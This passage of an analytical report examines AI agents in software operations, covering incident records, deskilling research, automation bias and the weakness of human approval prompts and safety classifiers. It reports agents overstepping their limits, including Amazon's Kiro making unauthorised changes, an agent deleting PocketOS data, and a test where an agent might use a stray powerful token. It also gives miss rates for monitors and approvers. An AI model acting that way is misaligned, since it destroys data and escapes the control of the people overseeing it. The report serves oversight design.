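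Even internal records depend on how staff describe a cause. A document prepared for the March 2026 meeting about Amazon's shopping site originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion corrected an error or hid a pattern.

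Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on press coverage, so a count of their entries would include allegations as well as confirmed failures. The OECD's AI-written entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* states that the coding tool Kiro made unauthorised changes and was involved in at least two outages. Amazon disputes the second outage and blames the first on permissions that a person had set.

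News coverage also favours unusual failures. The agent's deletion at PocketOS attracted wide attention, while a similar deletion eleven days earlier got one reply in a support forum. A database of only AI incidents would omit the earlier deletion, so it could not show whether agents delete data more often than people do. This bias will probably change as agents become common and their ordinary mistakes stop being news.

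The people who write the accounts have their own interests. Crane was in dispute with two suppliers and had contacted lawyers, Railway sells hosting and tools for agents, and Amazon sells Kiro. The Knight Capital order is more independent, but Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings, and the order focuses on breaches of the market access rule.

Case reports are more useful as a source of tests. A company could recreate the PocketOS incident in a copy of its systems by giving an agent a staging task with a broken credential and leaving a powerful token in an unrelated file. It could then run the task 300 times and count how often the agent uses the token. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a violation would put the upper limit on the violation rate at 1% for that agent in that situation. The company should still remove such tokens from its real systems, because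 one use in 100 runs would be far too many.

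## How the work of human operators would change

If an agent took over most of the payment company's repairs, the company's engineers would have to supervise it and step in when it failed. They would get less practice at making repairs, and the ones left to them would be harder. Operators of factories and aircraft faced this problem decades before language models existed.

### Bainbridge's argument

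In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator takes over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. But people remember knowledge they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who only watches does little of either.

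Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the system. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an engineer paged at 3 a.m. has no time to do that.

Asking people to watch the automation more closely does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where little happened. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If an agent restarted a service with a memory leak every night, the service's memory graph would look healthy until the leak became too fast for nightly restarts to control.

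Suppose eight engineers at the payment company share 50 incidents a month, about six each. If an agent resolves 90% of them, each engineer gets one about every seven weeks, always one the agent could not solve. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to intervene.

She based her argument on earlier studies of process plants and cockpits. It applies to software only if engineers also lose the skill of diagnosing faults.

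### Evidence that unused skills fade

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises research which found that automation in aviation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Other researchers have found that fine motor skills fade too. That disagreement matters little for software operations, where the work is almost entirely diagnosing problems and making decisions.

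The best evidence on how AI affects people's skills comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed.

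Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding one to 12% higher, so a moderate loss remains possible. AI had not raised these doctors' detection rate, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

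Experiments in programming instead measure how well people understand code that AI has just written for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users met more of the requirements but did much worse on questions about their own code. Both groups then had to extend their code with only the chatbot. The agent's users did little better, although they started from better code.

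In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted errors in single-function programs that 35 students, academics and developers had just completed. On average, participants found 11% more errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with an LLM, and finished the search 20% faster. The gap may be wider in a large system, where nobody can reread all the code during an outage.

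Studies of on-call engineers are much smaller. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) covers eight engineers on one team in two eight-week phases, which is too few people and too little time to measure a loss of skill. Overall, the evidence that AI makes experienced people worse at working alone is suggestive but weak. There is stronger evidence that people understand less of the work they delegate, and this problem matters more to an engineer who has to repair configuration that an agent wrote.

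### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

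People can also miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at cancers that an AI had failed to mark. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. An engineer might likewise overlook a faulty release because the agent left it off a list of possible causes.

Other studies find smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. The radiology figures therefore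 probably overstate how often an experienced engineer would follow a wrong diagnosis.

Training may not be enough to keep people from being misled by faulty advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Most approval screens create the same problem, because accepting a repair takes one click and rejecting it means starting an investigation. The screen could instead show the evidence and hold back the agent's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), this helped people check facts when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.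 An engineer could look at the failing measurements and recent changes, note a likely cause, and only then see the agent's proposal. That might take a minute, which is acceptable for a slow checkout but too long for a full outage with 4.32 minutes of error budget.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and attributes a loss of close attention to "approval fatigue". By August 2026, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

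An approval rate cannot show how carefully people read. Suppose 30 of 1,000 commands are harmful. A careful user who rejects only those 30 approves 97%, and so does a careless user who rejects 30 harmless ones. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they clearly read some of what they see, but they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

Anthropic tested attention directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the study's software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A bank's engineers would probably do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to them too, because it fits what Bainbridge wrote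 about vigilance.

Frequent permission prompts also lead people to switch them off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic now sends most such decisions to a classifier, a model that blocks actions it judges too risky. It stopped 89% of the commands in the experiment. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 harmful actions that Claude had actually attempted inside Anthropic, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if the reviewers are far more attentive than the testers were.

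### How much an approver reduces risk

In safety engineering, a human error probability is the chance that a person gets a given task wrong. For an approver, it is the share of bad changes that the approver lets through. Suppose the payment company's agent performs 1,500 rollouts a month and gets 1% of them, or 15, wrong. The table applies miss rates from these experiments to those 15 rollouts and adds the highest miss rates the company could accept.

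| Share of bad changes the approver misses | Basis | Bad rollouts left each month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 14 |
| 86% | All testers | 13 |
| 55% | Very experienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | 8 |
| 26% | Limit if the canary misses one bad rollout in ten | 4 |
| 3% | Limit without a canary | Fewer than 1 |

None of the measured rates comes from deployment work, but all are well above what the company can accept. Even SIL 1, the least strict safety level, allows a function to fail no more than one time in ten, while an approver who misses 55% of bad changes removes less than half the risk.

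A human approver may add even less protection when another check has already screened the commands. The classifier in Anthropic's experiment missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, barely more than the classifier alone. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

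The company can test its approvers with a small number of planted errors. If they reject ten in a row, it can be 95% confident that they miss no more than 26% of errors like those. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling approvers about each planted error right after their decision should limit that problem. For changes that delete data, the company should rely on a deterministic check and treat the approver as an additional safeguard.

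### Google's case against preserving manual skills

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that it is "counterproductive" to try to preserve manual intervention skills that do not scale. They want engineers to design the limits on agents, curate verified test data and govern what agents may do.

Those who favour limits over drills argue that if the company makes four times as many changes with the same staff, its engineers cannot read every change or repair every failure by hand, however well they have practised. A full outage can also use up a month's error budget before anyone reaches a desk. They add that a capacity check protects the service against every later mistake by an agent or a person, while a drill improves only the people who take part.

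Google would also move human review earlier by having engineers write and approve a detailed specification with the AI before it produces any code. The 39% rejection rate for plans, against 3% for individual commands, suggests that people think more carefully about decisions at this level. The results of Ji and colleagues also support settling the exact target before an agent acts. But reviewing intent misses errors in how the agent carries it out. For example, an engineer could reasonably approve giving the payment service more database connections, but the agent would still cause an outage if it set the limit to 60.

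Google's view has some historical support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests they did no lasting harm to people's skills, and that people and AI together are often more capable than before.

Google's argument is convincing for typing commands by hand but much weaker for diagnosis, because its own design still depends on people who can diagnose faults. AI Operator passes the incidents it cannot solve to engineers, and an engineer confirms or corrects the record of which repair worked. If engineers can no longer tell a right repair from a wrong one, Google's test data and its measurements of its agents will get worse. Setting a sensible limit of 900 connections also requires someone who knows how a database fails.

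Few developers seem to do the new kind of work yet. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI lets them do that they could not do before. Of these, 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 12.4% described new work such as building for and directing agents. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and its developers may be ahead of those at a bank. *Vibe Coding* (2026) summarises a Microsoft Research survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking and people with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Neither survey focused on site reliability engineers.

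### The case for drills

Airlines and nuclear plants train crews in simulated emergencies to maintain their manual skills, because people must sometimes take over a system that cannot safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight. A payment service has a similar constraint, since stopping it is itself a failure.

Bainbridge's view on speed partly matches Google's. She thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. To prepare for slower failures, she recommended that operators either control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator.

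Many of the worst software outages unfold slowly enough for human operators to intervene. The DynamoDB disruption lasted for hours, partly because engineers had no procedure for the overload it caused. At Knight Capital, practice in disconnecting from the market would have been more useful than skill in repairing the software.

Drills cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Aviation has not fully solved the problem either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites an audit which concluded that stronger oversight by the US aviation regulator could reduce the hazards of cockpit automation.

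Drills take a modest share of working time, about 2.5% if each of the payment company's eight engineers spends half a day a month on them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats keeping staff involved as an investment, since a company that involves them less produces more now but erodes skills it may need later. A company that considers only the immediate gain will probably practise too little.

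### On-call duty and code review

If an agent responded to alerts first, on-call engineers would get fewer pages, and each would come with a partly finished investigation. *DrP* (2025) describes three scenarios in which Meta's platform for automated investigations replaced between 4 and 20 manual steps with one, reading the results. These step counts do not show how well engineers would cope if the platform failed or its results were wrong.

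The company could record when each engineer last diagnosed an incident unaided, and give minor incidents to those who are out of practice. The drawback is that an engineer may take 30 minutes over a repair that the agent could finish in five. When a person takes over from the agent, the agent must stop acting, and the person needs a list of everything it has already changed.

More volume would strain code review more than any other practice. About three-quarters of new code at Google already comes from AI and goes to engineers for approval, according to *Managing the Human Fallback*. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, nine changes a day take a little over two hours to review, and four times as many take nine hours. At that volume, the payment company would have to leave routine edits to fixed checks.

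An organization should cap the number of reviews per person, because people may not notice the strain. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested 20 developers who had to respond to a small vibration while they studied code. With AI help they responded 11.2% more slowly, a sign of higher mental workload, yet they did not rate the task as harder.

### Rollbacks and error budgets

If a team makes 50 rollouts a day and traces a fault to a release from six hours earlier, about 12 later changes will already be live. At 200 rollouts a day, there will be about 50. Before rolling back, an engineer would have to know which of those changes depend on the faulty one and which contain security fixes. Few people could work this out during an outage, so the team has to decide how to reverse a change when it approves it. The team could require every risky change to have its own feature flag, and test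 that the service still works with the flag off.

Error budgets could also control how much an agent may do alone. Google's safety checks already factor in the remaining budget when assessing an action's risk. The payment company might reserve ten of its 43.2 minutes a month for outages the agent causes, and require approval for the agent's changes once those minutes are used up. But this would suddenly send 50 rollouts a day to engineers who had stopped reviewing them. It would be safer to suspend only the kind of change that failed and keep enough staff to handle those changes by hand.

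### Model updates and incident reviews

When a provider replaces the model, someone has to check whether the agent still works. Birol Yildiz, chief executive of the German incident-software company iLert, says in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* that iLert records its agent's live investigations and replays them with the new model. It then compares the old and new reports using either another language model or a text-similarity score. Similarity is a poor test of a repair, because two nearly identical reports can name different releases to roll back.

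Replays also need someone to establish which past investigations were right. Yildiz says users seldom rate the investigations, even when prompted. Labelling past incidents would therefore have to become a regular duty, as it is at Google.

Agents can also do much of the work of incident reviews. Google's command-line assistant can export a finished review, file the follow-up tasks and assign them to engineers. This saves time, but engineers also learn about a system by working out why it failed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 developers, in which those who delegated most to an AI while learning a new programming library scored lowest when tested later. The groups were small, and the developers chose how much to delegate. It would be sensible for the agent to compile the timeline and for a person to write the explanation, including why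 the checks let a harmful action through.

Some agents also propose changes to runbooks, the written instructions for handling incidents. At the company in the runbook study, on-call engineers are expected to update documentation, but nobody enforces this and active incidents come first. If an engineer approves a wrong instruction in a hurry, the agent could follow it the next time and cause a second incident.

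### Training junior staff

Junior engineers have traditionally learned by working on the routine faults that agents can now handle, and they may also find fewer jobs. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms has grown by 6% to 12%. These figures do not show how much of the fall is due to AI.

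Good tools can make inexperience hard to see. Meta reports that its platform lets junior engineers handle complex investigations. In the web game experiment, novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood less of it. A manager who looked only at finished work could not tell who would cope without the agent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who use agents from the start may never develop the skills they need to take over. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is mildly reassuring. Its seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI and were no worse afterwards than before, though some of them did few examinations in the last phase. But each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and a new engineer who works with an agent might never get comparable hands-on practice.

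Junior engineers could get that early practice from the recorded incidents that a company keeps for testing new models. An engineer would get the alerts and logs, write down a diagnosis and a repair, and only then compare them with the agent's answer and with what fixed the service. Before an engineer goes on call alone, the company could require them to diagnose a set number of incidents correctly without the agent, including some that the agent got wrong.
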